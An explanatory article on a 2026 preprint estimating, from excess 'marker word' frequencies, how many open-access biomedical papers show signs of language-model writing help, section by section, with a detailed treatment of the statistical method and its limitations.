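# Where traces of language models appear in biomedical papers, section by section

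## What did the August 2026 study examine?

In an August 2026 preprint, a paper posted online before journal review, Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Dmitry Kobak estimated that about 89% of open-access biomedical papers published in December 2025 show signs that a large language model helped write or edit them. For passages of equal length, the team estimated the share at 68% in the Discussion, where researchers interpret their findings, and 32% in the Methods, where they describe what they did.

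A large language model, or language model for short, is a program such as ChatGPT that produces and rewrites text. Researchers use these programs for both editing and drafting. In editing, the model rewords text that a person wrote. For example, a team writing up a small trial of calf stretching against night-time leg cramps might ask the model to correct the grammar of "The patient were stretching the calf each night before to sleep", translate a paragraph from Portuguese into English, or make a clumsy page read more smoothly. The team might also jot down its findings in five lines and ask for two paragraphs on what they mean, which is drafting because the model produces the sentences itself. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) lists better grammar, rhetoric and readability, help with translation into English,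 and quick summaries as the reasons scientists use these programs.

The earlier study covered only abstracts, and the August preprint extends the work to full papers. Holzwarth, of the University of Tübingen in Germany, ran the statistical analyses and drafted the text. According to a China Science Daily news story, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), Kobak, now at Ghent University in Belgium, at first suspected that the team had made a mistake and trusted the result only after repeated checks. His suspicion is easy to understand, because the final version of the earlier study gave a minimum of 13.5% for 2024 abstracts. The team has made its code public and the papers are free to download, so others can rerun the count.

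### What a trace is

The study of abstracts started from marker words, which are style words whose use jumped after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Kobak and his co-authors searched 14.4 million English abstracts in PubMed, the US database of biomedical literature, and compared each word's frequency in 2024 with its trend from 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected from that trend. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 4.5 percentage points above its trend.

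The evidence of language model use is the excess use of "potential" across more than a million abstracts a year. A single abstract containing the word proves nothing, since many authors used it in 2015. Kobak and colleagues took the idea from research on excess mortality during the Covid pandemic, in which statisticians compare the deaths in a given year with the number expected from earlier years. This comparison estimates how many extra deaths occurred, but it can't identify which deaths they were.

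A trace is a statistical sign in published text that a language model helped to write or edit it. The 89% figure is estimated from word frequencies across a whole month of papers, without identifying the individual papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also estimates use across a set of texts rather than paper by paper. It covers 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024.

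A trace does not show how much a language model contributed to a paper. Andrew Gray of University College London, whom 王 quotes, points out that current detection tools cannot distinguish a paper that a model generated in full from one whose grammar it only polished, because both end up with similar wording. So a model may have contributed a great deal or very little to a paper in the 89%.

A trace is also not evidence of misconduct, because an author can fully follow journal editors' guidance on language models and still publish a paper full of marker words. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose guidance for authors is widely used, describes the use of language models as "ubiquitous". It asks users to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, and it holds humans responsible for the accuracy of anything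 the tool helped to produce.

### The parts of a biomedical paper

Reports of original medical research usually have an Abstract followed by four main sections: Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion. ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* describes the purpose of each. The table lists these purposes alongside sentences that the imaginary leg-cramp team might write.

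| Part | Its job | A sentence from the imaginary trial |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Give the purpose, basic procedures, main findings and conclusions in brief | "In 60 adults with night-time leg cramps, six weeks of calf stretching before bed led to 1.2 fewer cramps a week than no stretching." |
| Introduction | Explain the problem, why it matters and what the study set out to find | "Leg cramps disturb the sleep of many older people, yet it remains unclear whether stretching prevents them." |
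| Methods | Describe how the team did the study, and why in that way | "Participants stretched each calf against a wall for 30 seconds, three times, in the hour before bed." |
| Results | Report the data, most important findings first | "In week six the stretching group had a mean of 2.1 cramps and the control group 3.3 (difference 1.2, 95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.0)." |
| Discussion | Interpret the findings, compare them with other evidence, state limitations and implications | "Stretching may calm overactive nerves in the calf, although participants knew which group they were in, and this could have influenced their reports." |

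The Methods sentence describes a procedure. It specifies a wall, a number of seconds, a number of repetitions and a time of day. Changing any of them would make it a different trial, so the writer has only a little freedom in the wording. ICMJE asks for enough detail in this section, including the manufacturer of the equipment and the version of the statistical software, for others with access to the data to reproduce the results.

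The Discussion sentence is interpretive. Its author had to choose a mechanism to propose, decide that "may" was the right strength for the claim, and weigh a limitation against it. Another researcher with the same data could have written "probably", proposed a different mechanism, or led with the limitation. Because this section depends on judgement, the guidance is that authors should consider their findings alongside all the evidence and avoid conclusions that the data do not adequately support.

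Real papers don't divide so neatly. A Methods section should also give reasons for the design, which takes some argument, and a Discussion often opens with a summary of the results. An Introduction contains both an argument that the problem is important and a plain statement of the study's aim. The Abstract has to fit a little of everything into a few hundred words, and the ICMJE notes that it is the only part many readers read.

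### Which papers the team counted

The papers come from PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive of full-text articles in biomedicine and the life sciences. The US National Library of Medicine runs the archive, which has been online since 2000, according to PubMed Central's *About PMC*. The team could use only the archive's Open Access Subset, which contains articles and preprints under Creative Commons or similar licences that allow more reuse than traditional copyright does, according to PubMed Central's *PMC Open Access Subset*. The study therefore excludes papers behind a paywall and papers that are free to read in PMC but lack such a licence.

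The team began with 7,125,722 papers and discarded most of them. It removed papers that were not in English, using a language-detection program where the file did not specify a language, and papers without a publication date. Because journals use different headings for the same section, the team then standardized them. It changed "Findings", "Main results" and "Experimental results" to "Results", and "Data" and "Experimental methods" to "Methods". If a paper then had two sections with the same title, the team joined them. It treated an untitled opening section as the Introduction and dropped any other untitled section.

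The study kept only papers with all four main sections, the most common structure in the data. Each of these sections, and the Abstract, had to be at least 250 characters long, or roughly 40 words. That left 1,602,404 papers. The estimates use the 1,194,287 of these dated from 2017 to 2025, about one in six of the papers in the initial set. The study included the years before ChatGPT to show how often researchers used the marker words without its help.

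Strict selection helps the comparison between sections because every paper in the sample has an Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion. The gap between Discussion and Methods therefore cannot come from comparing one group of researchers' Discussions with another group's Methods.

The 89% therefore describes mainly papers with separate, conventional sections. Case reports, narrative reviews and editorials often have a looser structure, as ICMJE notes, and most of them will have dropped out. So will research papers that merge Results and Discussion under one heading. Leaving out narrative reviews may, if anything, have lowered the overall figure, because they consist largely of the sort of prose found in Introductions and Discussions.

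The restriction to open licences could well have raised the 89% figure. Kobak and colleagues found language model use in at least 19% of 2024 abstracts in MDPI journals and 18% in Frontiers journals, both large open-access publishers, against at least 6% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined. They cautioned that selective journals take longer to publish, so a rise in use shows up in them later, and that some authors may be better at spotting and deleting the words that give a model away. Even so, applying the 89% to paywalled journals without further evidence would be rash, and researchers whom 王 cites give a similar warning about the scientific literature as a whole.

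Based on the first author's first affiliation, China accounts for 246,000 of the sample's papers since 2017, the United States for 208,178 and the United Kingdom for 64,347. Where the country is known, papers from places without a native English-speaking majority outnumber the rest by more than two to one (719,959 to 333,161). A large part of the sample therefore probably comes from people writing in a second language, for whom translation and correction are obvious uses of a language model.

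A smaller problem is that PMC can contain the same paper twice. Some funders require researchers to deposit preprints there, and the archive keeps a preprint even if a journal version arrives later.

### When the authors wrote them

The papers were published in December 2025 but written earlier, because manuscripts go through review and revision before publication. Kobak and colleagues mention that computational fields often publish faster than many biomedical or clinical ones. Much of the text probably dates from the first half or the middle of 2025. Some of it will be older, and passages added in response to reviewers may be more recent.

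A lag of some months matters when use is growing this fast. 王 gives the preprint's full-year figures as 52% of papers in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and the figure for December 2025 was well above that year's average. If use kept rising while these papers were in review, the 89% figure understates how many researchers were writing with a language model by the time the papers came out.

### How long each section is

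The sections differ greatly in length. The median given here is for all papers in the sample, and the range covers the middle 90% of section lengths.

| Part | Median length in words | Range for nine papers in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | from 148 to 449 |
| Introduction | 595 | from 246 to 1,314 |
| Methods | 1,270 | from 433 to 3,452 |
| Results | 1,852 | from 487 to 5,354 |
| Discussion | 1,179 | from 510 to 2,284 |

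These lengths complicate comparisons between sections. Suppose the leg-cramp team asks a model to reword one paragraph of its Results. The whole section then counts as having had help, even if the team wrote the other 1,700 words itself, and a longer section has more paragraphs that a model might have reworded. The preprint therefore contains two kinds of estimate. The whole-section figure is the share of papers with a trace anywhere in a given section. For the equal-length figure, the researchers took a 255-word passage from a random place in each section and based the estimate on those passages alone.

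The team chose passages of 255 words because that was the median length of an Abstract in the data it first explored. The median in the final sample is slightly lower, so the study used more than half of the Abstracts whole. A typical Methods section is about five times as long as a passage, and a typical Results section about seven times. Over 50% of papers have a trace somewhere in the Methods, but the share for a random passage is 32%. The 68% for the Discussion is also based on passages of this length, and a typical Discussion is slightly shorter than a typical Methods section, so the gap between the two sections does not come from Discussions being longer.

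## How can word counts show how often language models were used?

When a word becomes far more common than its past use would predict, and nothing in science explains the change, the excess gives a minimum for the share of texts that a language model touched. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* to calculate a minimum share of assisted abstracts. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used the same word list with a different calculation to estimate the share itself.

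### Excess vocabulary

The 2025 paper is the journal version of the study of abstracts, extended to cover all of 2024. It covers 15.1 million English-language PubMed abstracts from 2010 onwards. The team recorded which words each abstract contained, not how many times each appeared, so an abstract that used "crucial" five times counted the same as one that used it once. A word's frequency in a year is the share of that year's abstracts that contain it.

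The team projected each word's expected frequency from its frequencies in 2021 and 2022. If the word had become more common between those years, they assumed it would keep rising by the same amount each year. If it had become less common, they held it at its 2022 level. The expected frequency could therefore never fall, which makes the excess a conservative estimate. For "potential", the excess over the whole of 2024 was 5.2 percentage points. If language models caused this excess, they were used on at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts.

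Scientific vocabulary changes every year, so an unusual rise in a word's frequency is not enough to show that language models caused it. Kobak and colleagues compared words' actual frequencies with those predicted by earlier trends for each year from 2013. New diseases produced clear increases, and "zika" was 40 times as frequent in 2017 as its trend predicted. But such words stayed rare, and between 2013 and 2019 no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point. The pandemic brought larger increases, with 190 excess words in 2021. There were 454 in 2024.

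The kind of excess word also changed. The team sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably", without looking at the year each came from. The pandemic words were almost all content words. In 2024, almost all the excess words were style words. There were 379 of these, and two-thirds were verbs. A new virus explains why authors began to write "remdesivir", but it is much harder to think of a discovery that would make authors across biomedicine write "underscores" about 14 times as often as expected, a year or so after ChatGPT came out.

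These 379 style words are the marker words. Each appears in only some of the assisted abstracts, so the team counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. They used two sets with no words in common. The first held 291 rare words, each found in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and its excess was 13.6 percentage points. The second held ten common words, including "across", "crucial", "insights" and "within", and its excess was 13.4 points. The average of these two figures is the 13.5% minimum for 2024. For comparison, four words that nearly any Covid paper would contain had a combined excess of 6.9 points in 2021, at the height of that literature.

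### From an excess to a lower bound

Holzwarth and colleagues first checked that the 379 words followed the same pattern in their own sample, and almost all had become more common in PMC abstracts by 2025. They then replaced the two-year projection with a longer one. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its monthly frequency from January 2018 to December 2022 and extended the line to the end of 2025. The extended line gives the baseline frequency, p_human, which is the share of texts that would contain the word if nobody used a language model, and q is the observed frequency.

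In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these". Extending the line fitted to earlier years gives 33%. The difference is 17 percentage points, so the 2025 method would give a final estimate that at least 17% of abstracts were written with help from a language model.

Counting only the abstracts that could have gained the word "these" gives a tighter bound. Out of 100 abstracts, 33 would have contained it anyway. If a language model reworded some of those and kept the word, that would not add to the excess. Of the other 67, 17 gained the word, or about a quarter. If authors whose abstracts would have contained "these" anyway used language models as often as everyone else, then at least a quarter of all the abstracts were written with a language model's help.

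The preprint derives the same result from an equation for a mixture of two kinds of text. Let β be the share of texts that a language model helped to write or edit. The remaining share, 1 − β, contains the word with frequency p_human. The assisted texts contain it with some other frequency, p_LLM. The observed frequency is the average of the two, weighted by how many texts there are of each kind:

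q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

Solving for β gives

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

The team can count q and project p_human, but it can't directly measure p_LLM, the assisted frequency, because nobody knows which texts are assisted. Other researchers have tried to measure it by prompting a language model to write scientific text and counting the words in the output, but the result depends on the model and prompts they choose. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies that used this method on the same set of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated the assisted share at 35% and 18%.

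Their own solution is to avoid measuring p_LLM at all. It is a proportion, so it cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it can be and β as small as it can be:

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

For "these" this is 0.17 / 0.67, or 0.25, the same quarter as before. The right-hand side can also take another form, which makes its meaning easier to see:

1 − (1 − q) / (1 − p_human)

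Here 1 − q is the share of texts that lack the word, and 1 − p_human is the share that would have lacked it without language models. In December 2025, 50 of every 100 abstracts lacked "these", while the trend predicted 67. Dividing 50 by 67 gives 0.75, so abstracts without the word were a quarter rarer than expected. All the estimates in the preprint measure how much rarer texts without a marker word have become than expected.

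### Why the team pooled many words

The bound of 25% from "these" and the preprint's final estimate of 68% for abstracts in the same month can both be right. If 68% of abstracts were assisted, the mixture equation gives a p_LLM of about 0.58, meaning that about 58% of assisted abstracts contained "these" and 42% did not. In the calculation, those 42% are indistinguishable from abstracts written without a model.

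Substituting the mixture equation into the bound shows how much of β the bound captures:

bound = β × [1 − (1 − p_LLM) / (1 − p_human)]

The fraction inside the brackets is the share of assisted texts that lack a marker word divided by the share of unassisted texts that lack it. For "these" it is 42 / 67, so the bound is only 37% of β. To bring the bound close to β, the team needed a test that assisted texts almost never fail but unassisted texts still fail fairly often.

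Counting texts that contain at least one word from a large set comes closer to such a test, if the set contains the right words. Rare words alone give a low bound. The 200 rarest marker words in PMC abstracts gave a bound of just 11% for December 2025, less than half the bound from "these" alone. "Delves" is strong evidence of a language model when it appears, but most assisted abstracts contain neither "delves" nor any similar word.

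Adding more common words to the set raises the lower bound on model use at first. Eventually, though, nearly every text contains at least one of the words whether or not a model was involved, and the bound becomes sensitive to small errors in the projected trend. Suppose the trend predicts that 1% of texts will lack all the words and only 0.5% do. The bound is then 50%. If the correct prediction was 0.8%, 0.2 percentage points lower, the bound is 37.5%.

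The researchers therefore used the data to choose a stopping point. They tried 19 thresholds for word frequency in 2024, each defining a set of all the marker words rarer than that threshold. For each set they computed the bound for 2025 and its standard error, which combines the sampling noise in the observed frequency with the uncertainty of the extended line. They discarded any set whose standard error exceeded 2.5 percentage points and any set that at least 99.9% of unassisted texts would match. They then took the highest bound from the remaining sets.

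They made this choice separately for each section of the paper, since a set that works well for a 250-word Abstract would match almost every Results section. They chose the threshold from the figures for 2025 as a whole and kept it for every other year and month. This avoided picking the highest of 19 December results, which chance could have inflated. The December figures are still noisier than the annual ones. The 89% for full papers has a standard error of three points, which gives a range of roughly 83% to 95%, as long as the straight lines still hold three years after the last data used to fit them.

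### When a lower bound can serve as an estimate

Each step so far has produced a lower bound. The preprint treats the highest of these bounds as the estimated share, on the grounds that the best set usually matched nearly all texts, with q close to 1. If nearly all texts contain a marker word, nearly all assisted texts do too, so p_LLM is also close to 1 and replacing it with 1 changes little.

The bound depends on the share of assisted texts that contain none of the marker words, relative to the same share for unassisted texts. Both shares shrink as more marker words are added. If 2% of assisted texts and 10% of unassisted texts contain none of them, the bound misses a fifth of β even though p_LLM is 0.98.

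In their preprint, Holzwarth and colleagues compared countries using a smaller, fixed set of 251 words. Although 95% of full papers in 2025 contained at least one of these words, the set gave an estimate of 68% for language model use. The larger set chosen for full papers gave 77% for the same papers. If the larger set is sound, the smaller one missed at least nine percentage points. The larger set may also miss some use, since it was chosen partly because even larger sets were too noisy. If so, the published estimates would tend to be low.

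The mixture equation's use of one baseline for everybody works in the opposite direction. It assumes that people who took up language models would otherwise have used marker words as often as people who did not. The country figures suggest they would have used them less often. In 2022, 92% of papers from countries with a native English-speaking majority contained one of the 251 words, against 79% of papers from other countries. Estimated language model use in 2025 was much higher in the other countries, at 72% against 37%.

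The calculation measures how much rarer papers without marker words have become, so it gives most weight to the authors who used to write such papers, who also adopted language models most. The effect could be several percentage points. Averaging 72% and 37%, weighted by the number of papers in each group, gives about 61%, while the estimate for all papers together, from the same 251 words, is 68%. This comparison is rough, because the paper counts run from 2017 to 2025 and some papers have no known country. Still, the effect means that the highest bound is not strictly a lower bound and can be too high or too low.

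### The simulation

Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on 100,000 simulated texts whose true β they knew. Each text was a row of 500 yes-or-no entries, one for each marker word. Each word had its own baseline frequency, about 4% on average, and appeared between 1.5 and 6 times as often in assisted texts. The team varied the share of assisted texts from 0% to 100% and ran the whole procedure each time, including the choice of threshold. The estimate was always within two percentage points of the true value. The largest simple gap, which the 2025 method would have reported, was far too low.

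The procedure does well here because assisted texts are much less likely than unassisted ones to contain none of the chosen words. Suppose there are 25 words, which appear on average in 4% of unassisted texts and 15% of assisted ones. If each word appears independently of the others, about 36% of unassisted texts will contain none of them, compared with under 2% of assisted texts. The bound is then 95% of β. With 50 words, 13% of unassisted texts and hardly any assisted ones contain none, and the bound is practically equal to β.

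This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. In the simulation, every assisted text had the same raised chance of containing each word, as if all authors asked for the same amount of help. In practice, an author who has a model rewrite a paragraph may get "crucial", "insights" and "underscores" together, while one who has it correct verb endings may get none of them. Marker words would then cluster in some assisted texts and be missing from others, so adding words to the set would catch lightly edited texts only slowly. The simulation contains no such texts, so it cannot be used to estimate how many the method misses. If they are more common in some sections than in others, p_LLM will differ between sections too.

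The simulation also made the baseline easy to estimate. The team generated one batch of texts to represent the years before ChatGPT and another for the years after, and the unassisted texts in both followed the same word frequencies. The team therefore had no trend to project, so the result confirms that the arithmetic works when the baseline is right but doesn't show whether the projection for 2025 is right.

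A harder test is to run the procedure on real papers using words that language models are not expected to favour, so the correct estimate is zero. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, did this with the full texts of astronomy papers. The estimator of Holzwarth and her co-authors gave an assisted share for 2025 of 47% with 38 marker words and 51% with ten neutral words, including "galaxy", "observed" and "temperature".

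Saad and Ting attribute this to papers becoming longer. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. A line fitted to earlier years accounts for part of this growth, but evidently not enough of it in astronomy. Small errors in the projection also matter most for words like "observed", which very few full papers lack.

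This is a serious objection to using the method on full papers, and the biomedical preprint reports no comparable test with neutral words. However, the objection does not show that the 89% is too high. Saad and Ting's own model, which counts marker words in proportion to a paper's length, gave an estimate of 54% for astronomy in 2025, somewhat above the 47% from the method they were criticizing. Their objection is also much weaker against the equal-length figures, because those passages are 255 words long in both 2018 and 2025.

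### Why the new figures are higher than the old ones

The 2025 paper reported language model use in at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024, while the preprint estimates 31%. Kobak, quoted by 王, attributes the preprint's higher numbers to a method that is more sensitive to language model use and estimates the share directly instead of setting a minimum.

According to the mixture equation, the simple gap equals β × (p_LLM − p_human). It would equal β only if every assisted text contained a marker word and no unassisted text did. Rare words are missing from many assisted texts, and common words also appear in unassisted ones, so no choice of words will bring the gap close to β. With words like those in the simulation, the gap peaks at 47% of β, for a set of about a dozen words. Dividing by 1 − p_human corrects for unassisted texts that contain marker words, which lets the team use much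 larger sets. This alone would be expected to produce a rise about as large as the one from 13.5% to 31%.

The two word sets in the 2025 paper agreed closely, at 13.6 and 13.4 points. This was good evidence that the excess was real, but weak evidence that the true share was near 13.5%, because both sets were subject to the same ceiling. Holzwarth and colleagues list three studies that used simple gaps for 2024, on abstracts or full papers from several databases, and all three estimates are between 12% and 16%.

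The change of method may not account for the whole rise, because the 13.5% covers all suitable English abstracts in PubMed, while the 31% covers only those from open-access papers with four conventional sections. The older method's minimums were already well above 13.5% for two large open-access publishers, so it might well have given a higher figure for this sample too. Recalculating the 2024 share for all PubMed abstracts with the new formula would separate the effect of the method from that of the sample.

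A third way of using marker words gives results in between. In a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Siler, of the University of Toronto, analyzed 7.3 million full-text articles published from 2020 to 2025 by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS. He compiled 228 words whose use had risen sharply after 2022 and scored each article by how often they appeared relative to its length, which avoids the difficulty with longer papers. He estimated that 57% of articles from 2025 showed the influence of a language model.

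Holzwarth and colleagues argue that this is an underestimate too. As they describe it, the calculation compares the distribution of scores before and after 2022 and counts the part that no longer overlaps as the share of assisted papers. The distributions overlap because some people already used "notably" and "crucial" often in 2019, and some assisted papers contain few such words. The calculation treats assisted papers within the overlap as unassisted. If 80 papers in 100 were assisted and a quarter of those had scores typical of earlier years, the result would be close to 60%.

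| Year | Full biomedical papers in PMC (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Full articles from four publishers (Siler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% | 12% |
| 2024 | 52% | 36% |
| 2025 | 77% | 57% |

The two series rise together, with the biomedical one always higher. Overlapping scores would produce a difference in this direction, but so might the choice of papers, because Siler's articles come from many disciplines, which differ widely in their use of language models. Nobody has counted actual users, so neither column can be checked directly. The closest check is a survey that the publisher Wiley ran in July and August 2025, which Holzwarth and her co-authors cite in support of their figures. Over 70% of respondents reported using language models for help with writing, such as copyediting or translation. That is close to the preprint's 77% for the year, but the survey had only a few hundred respondents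 per question and included people who work in healthcare and other fields outside academia.

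## Which sections carry the strongest traces?

Traces are most common in the Discussion and the Abstract and least common in the Methods. The table shows Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for papers published in December 2025, with standard errors (in percentage points) in brackets.

| Part | Trace anywhere in the section | Trace in a random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% (2) | 67% (2) |
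| Introduction | 63% (2) | 59% (2) |
| Methods | 54% (2) | 32% (4) |
| Results | 58% (2) | 46% (2) |
| Discussion | 78% (2) | 68% (2) |
| Full paper | 89% (3) | 40% (3) |

"Full paper" here means the four main sections combined, without the Abstract. The 40% figure for a passage from anywhere in the paper is low partly because Methods and Results make up most of a paper's words, and probably also because a single set of marker words is used for very different kinds of text.

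The five parts rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. The Discussion leads the Methods by 24 points on whole sections and by 36 at equal length. Results and Methods are 4 points apart on whole sections, not much more than the combined standard error of about 3. At equal length they are 14 points apart, about three times the combined standard error for that comparison.

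Accounts of the study give two different figures for Results sections, both correct, because they draw on different columns. 王 reported traces in 78% of Discussions and 58% of Results sections, which are the whole-section figures. Monnerat (2026), in the newsletter post *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, reported 46% for Results, which is the equal-length figure.

### Why long sections get higher figures

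A long section is more likely to contain "potential" or "these" even if nobody used a language model. The method already corrects for this effect of length, because its baseline comes from sections of the same kind in earlier years and so includes those ordinary uses.

This comparison does not correct for length, and longer sections give authors more chances to use a model. Sections could therefore differ widely even if authors were equally likely to use a model for any passage. Suppose they decided separately for each 255-word passage, with a 10% chance of using a model each time. An Abstract is about one passage long, so 10% of Abstracts would have had help. A typical Methods section is about five passages long, so the chance that at least one of them had help would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For a Results section of seven passages, it would be 52%.

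The true effect of section length is smaller than this, because authors don't decide passage by passage whether to use a language model. But it can still change how the sections rank. In 2023, the whole-section estimate was 11% for Methods and 9% for Abstracts, which are about five times shorter. At equal length, it was 3% for Methods and 10% for Abstracts.

Length also affects how easily the method detects a model's help. A model has more chances to use a marker word when it rewords 1,200 words than when it rewords 250, so lightly edited text is more likely to contain one if it is long.

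Differences in length also complicate comparisons between types of article. Kousha and Thelwall, in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), searched full texts in PMC for "underscore" and its other forms. In 2025 the word appeared in 44% of review articles, 29.9% of research papers and 27.9% of case reports. They point out that reviews tend to be much longer, which may explain part of the difference. The figures for 2022 were 4.2%, 3.2% and 1.1%, so the share rose about 25-fold in case reports and ninefold in research papers. Because case reports are usually short, they may well use the word more often relative to their length than research papers do, even though the two shares were similar in 2025.

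The equal-length figures avoid most of this problem because passages from every section give a model roughly the same amount of text in which to leave a trace. The lengths match less closely for Abstracts, since more than half are shorter than 255 words, so their 67% may be a little low compared with the figure for Discussions. The two figures are only one percentage point apart, which is too close to tell which section ranks first.

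### How the gap has changed since 2023

Estimated use rose in every section each year. The next table gives the equal-length figures, whose standard errors are one or two points for the full years.

| Part | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| Abstract | 10% | 32% | 54% | 67% |
| Introduction | 10% | 30% | 48% | 59% |
| Results | 8% | 20% | 35% | 46% |
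| Methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |

In 2023, traces of language models were nearly equally strong in the Abstract, Introduction, Results and Discussion, and weaker in the Methods. In 2024, the Results also showed weaker traces than the Abstract, Introduction and Discussion. Each section's set of marker words stayed the same, so changes to the word list cannot explain how a section's result changed from year to year.

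The gap between Discussion and Methods grew from 7 percentage points in 2023 to 21 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. Each gap has a standard error of about 3 points if the errors in the two sections are independent, so the growth is much larger than the noise. In December 2025 the gap was 36 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points.

By contrast, the ratio between the two sections fell from about three in 2023 to 2.5 in 2024 and two in 2025. This fall is much less certain, and the ratio may not have fallen at all. The 2023 estimate for Methods is 3% with a standard error of 2 points, so the true share could have been anything from practically zero to 7%. At 7%, the share for Discussions would have been only about 1.4 times as high. The standard errors allow a ratio between roughly 1.8 and 3.4 for 2024, and between 1.7 and 2.4 for 2025. The December 2025 figure of "twice as common" could be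 anything from about 1.6 to 2.7 times.

A fall in the ratio of the Discussion share to the Methods share would not show that Methods sections were catching up, because shares cannot exceed 100%. Once 68% of Discussion passages have a trace, the ratio can be three only if the Methods share is as low as 23%, and it must approach one if use becomes universal. Odds, the number of assisted passages for every unassisted one, have no such ceiling. In 2024, 35% of Discussion passages and 14% of Methods passages were assisted, which gives odds of 0.54 and 0.16. The odds were therefore 3.3 times as high in the Discussion. They were 3.4 times as high in 2025 and 4.5 times as high in December, although the uncertainty in the December figure is wide enough to include 3.4. By this measure, the difference between the sections has stayed about the same or grown as use has spread.

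Methods passages lag behind Discussion passages. They reached 32% in December 2025, still a little below the Discussion average for 2024.

All of these increases may be underestimates. In astronomy papers, Saad and Ting found that assisted text used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026, as authors began avoiding words associated with language models. The biomedical word list dates from 2024. If biomedical authors have done the same, the list will miss more assisted text in late 2025 than it did in 2024, especially in short passages, which may contain only one or two marker words.

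### How traces are spread inside a section

The two columns of the first table also indicate how much of a section had help. A passage can have had help only if its section did, so dividing the equal-length figure by the whole-section figure gives the chance that a random passage has a trace, given that its section has one. The preprint does not report this ratio, which is calculated here from its published table.

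Among Discussion sections with any trace of a language model, the share of passages with a trace is 0.87 (0.68 / 0.78), compared with 0.59 (0.32 / 0.54) for Methods sections. The standard errors give ranges of roughly 0.80 to 0.94 for the Discussion and 0.44 to 0.74 for the Methods. The figures for the whole of 2025, which are less noisy for Methods, are almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.61.

The Discussion and Methods ratios can be compared fairly because a 255-word passage covers 22% of a typical Discussion and 20% of a typical Methods section. The ratios of 0.94 for the Introduction and 0.99 for the Abstract mean little, because a passage covers 43% of a typical Introduction and all of a typical Abstract. The Results ratio of 0.79 is higher than the Methods ratio, even though a passage covers only 14% of a typical Results section, which should make the assisted parts easier to miss.

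The Abstract provides a check on the calculation. Most Abstracts went into both analyses whole, so the two estimates should be nearly equal, and the passage estimate should never be higher. For 2025 as a whole, the passage estimate is 54% and the whole-section estimate is 53%. Differences of about a point evidently arise because the team chose the marker words separately for whole sections and for passages. Such errors are far too small to explain the 22-point difference between the two Methods estimates.

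This difference is the largest for any section, and Holzwarth and colleagues conclude from it that language model use "was not uniform" throughout the Methods. The leg-cramp team, for example, might ask a model to write up the statistical analysis but leave the description of the stretch as it was. If many teams did this, the ratio would be well below one.

A mixture of heavy and light users would also produce this average. For example, if Methods sections had five passages each, and a model reworked all five in half of the assisted sections and only one in the other half, the average would be three passages in five, or 0.6. The average would be the same if a model reworked exactly three passages in every assisted section. It therefore does not show that a typical assisted Methods section is 59% machine-edited.

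When one passage of a Methods section had help from a language model, others usually did too, though less consistently than in the Discussion. If each of the five passages in a Methods section had an independent 32% chance of help, 85% of Methods sections would have a trace somewhere (1 − 0.68⁵ ≈ 0.85), but the estimate is 54%.

Light editing of the whole section could also explain the low ratio, as could patchy use. A lightly edited section might contain three or four marker words in 1,270 words of text, and a random passage could easily contain none of them, so the section would count as assisted but the passage would not. The calculation measures how widely the detectable traces are spread, and the editing may be more widespread than that.

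### How far the sections differ

The estimates are highest for Discussions and Abstracts, which are roughly tied. Introductions are 8 or 9 points lower, a difference of about three standard errors. Results are 13 points below Introductions, and Methods are 14 points below Results.

The difference between interpreting and reporting explains only part of this order. It fits the Discussion, which has the strongest traces, and the Methods, which have the weakest. It also fits Introductions that argue for the importance of a problem, since these are closer to the Discussion than to the Methods. But Results sections report data, and their traces are about halfway in strength between those in Introductions and Methods.

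The Abstract fits the division worst. It summarizes the procedures and findings as well as the conclusions, yet its share is 67%, well above the 51% that an equal mixture of passages from the four main sections would give. The comparison is loose, because an author can easily paste a whole Abstract into a chatbot, and help with any sentence of it may leave a trace. Still, something other than the amount of interpretation must be raising the figure for Abstracts.

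Traces are also common in Methods sections, which rank lowest. By December 2025, an estimated 54% of them had a trace somewhere, compared with an average of 46% for the whole of 2025. The December share was probably more than half, though two standard errors below the estimate is 50%. The December estimate for Methods was higher than the 2024 estimate for Discussion sections, which was 43%.

The whole-section figures also give some indication of whether the same papers have traces in several sections. The shares for the Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion add up to 2.53, so papers have traces in an average of 2.53 of these four sections. Only 89% of papers have any trace, and the average among those is about 2.8 sections. Both averages are calculated from the published table, so errors in the five estimates used would affect them.

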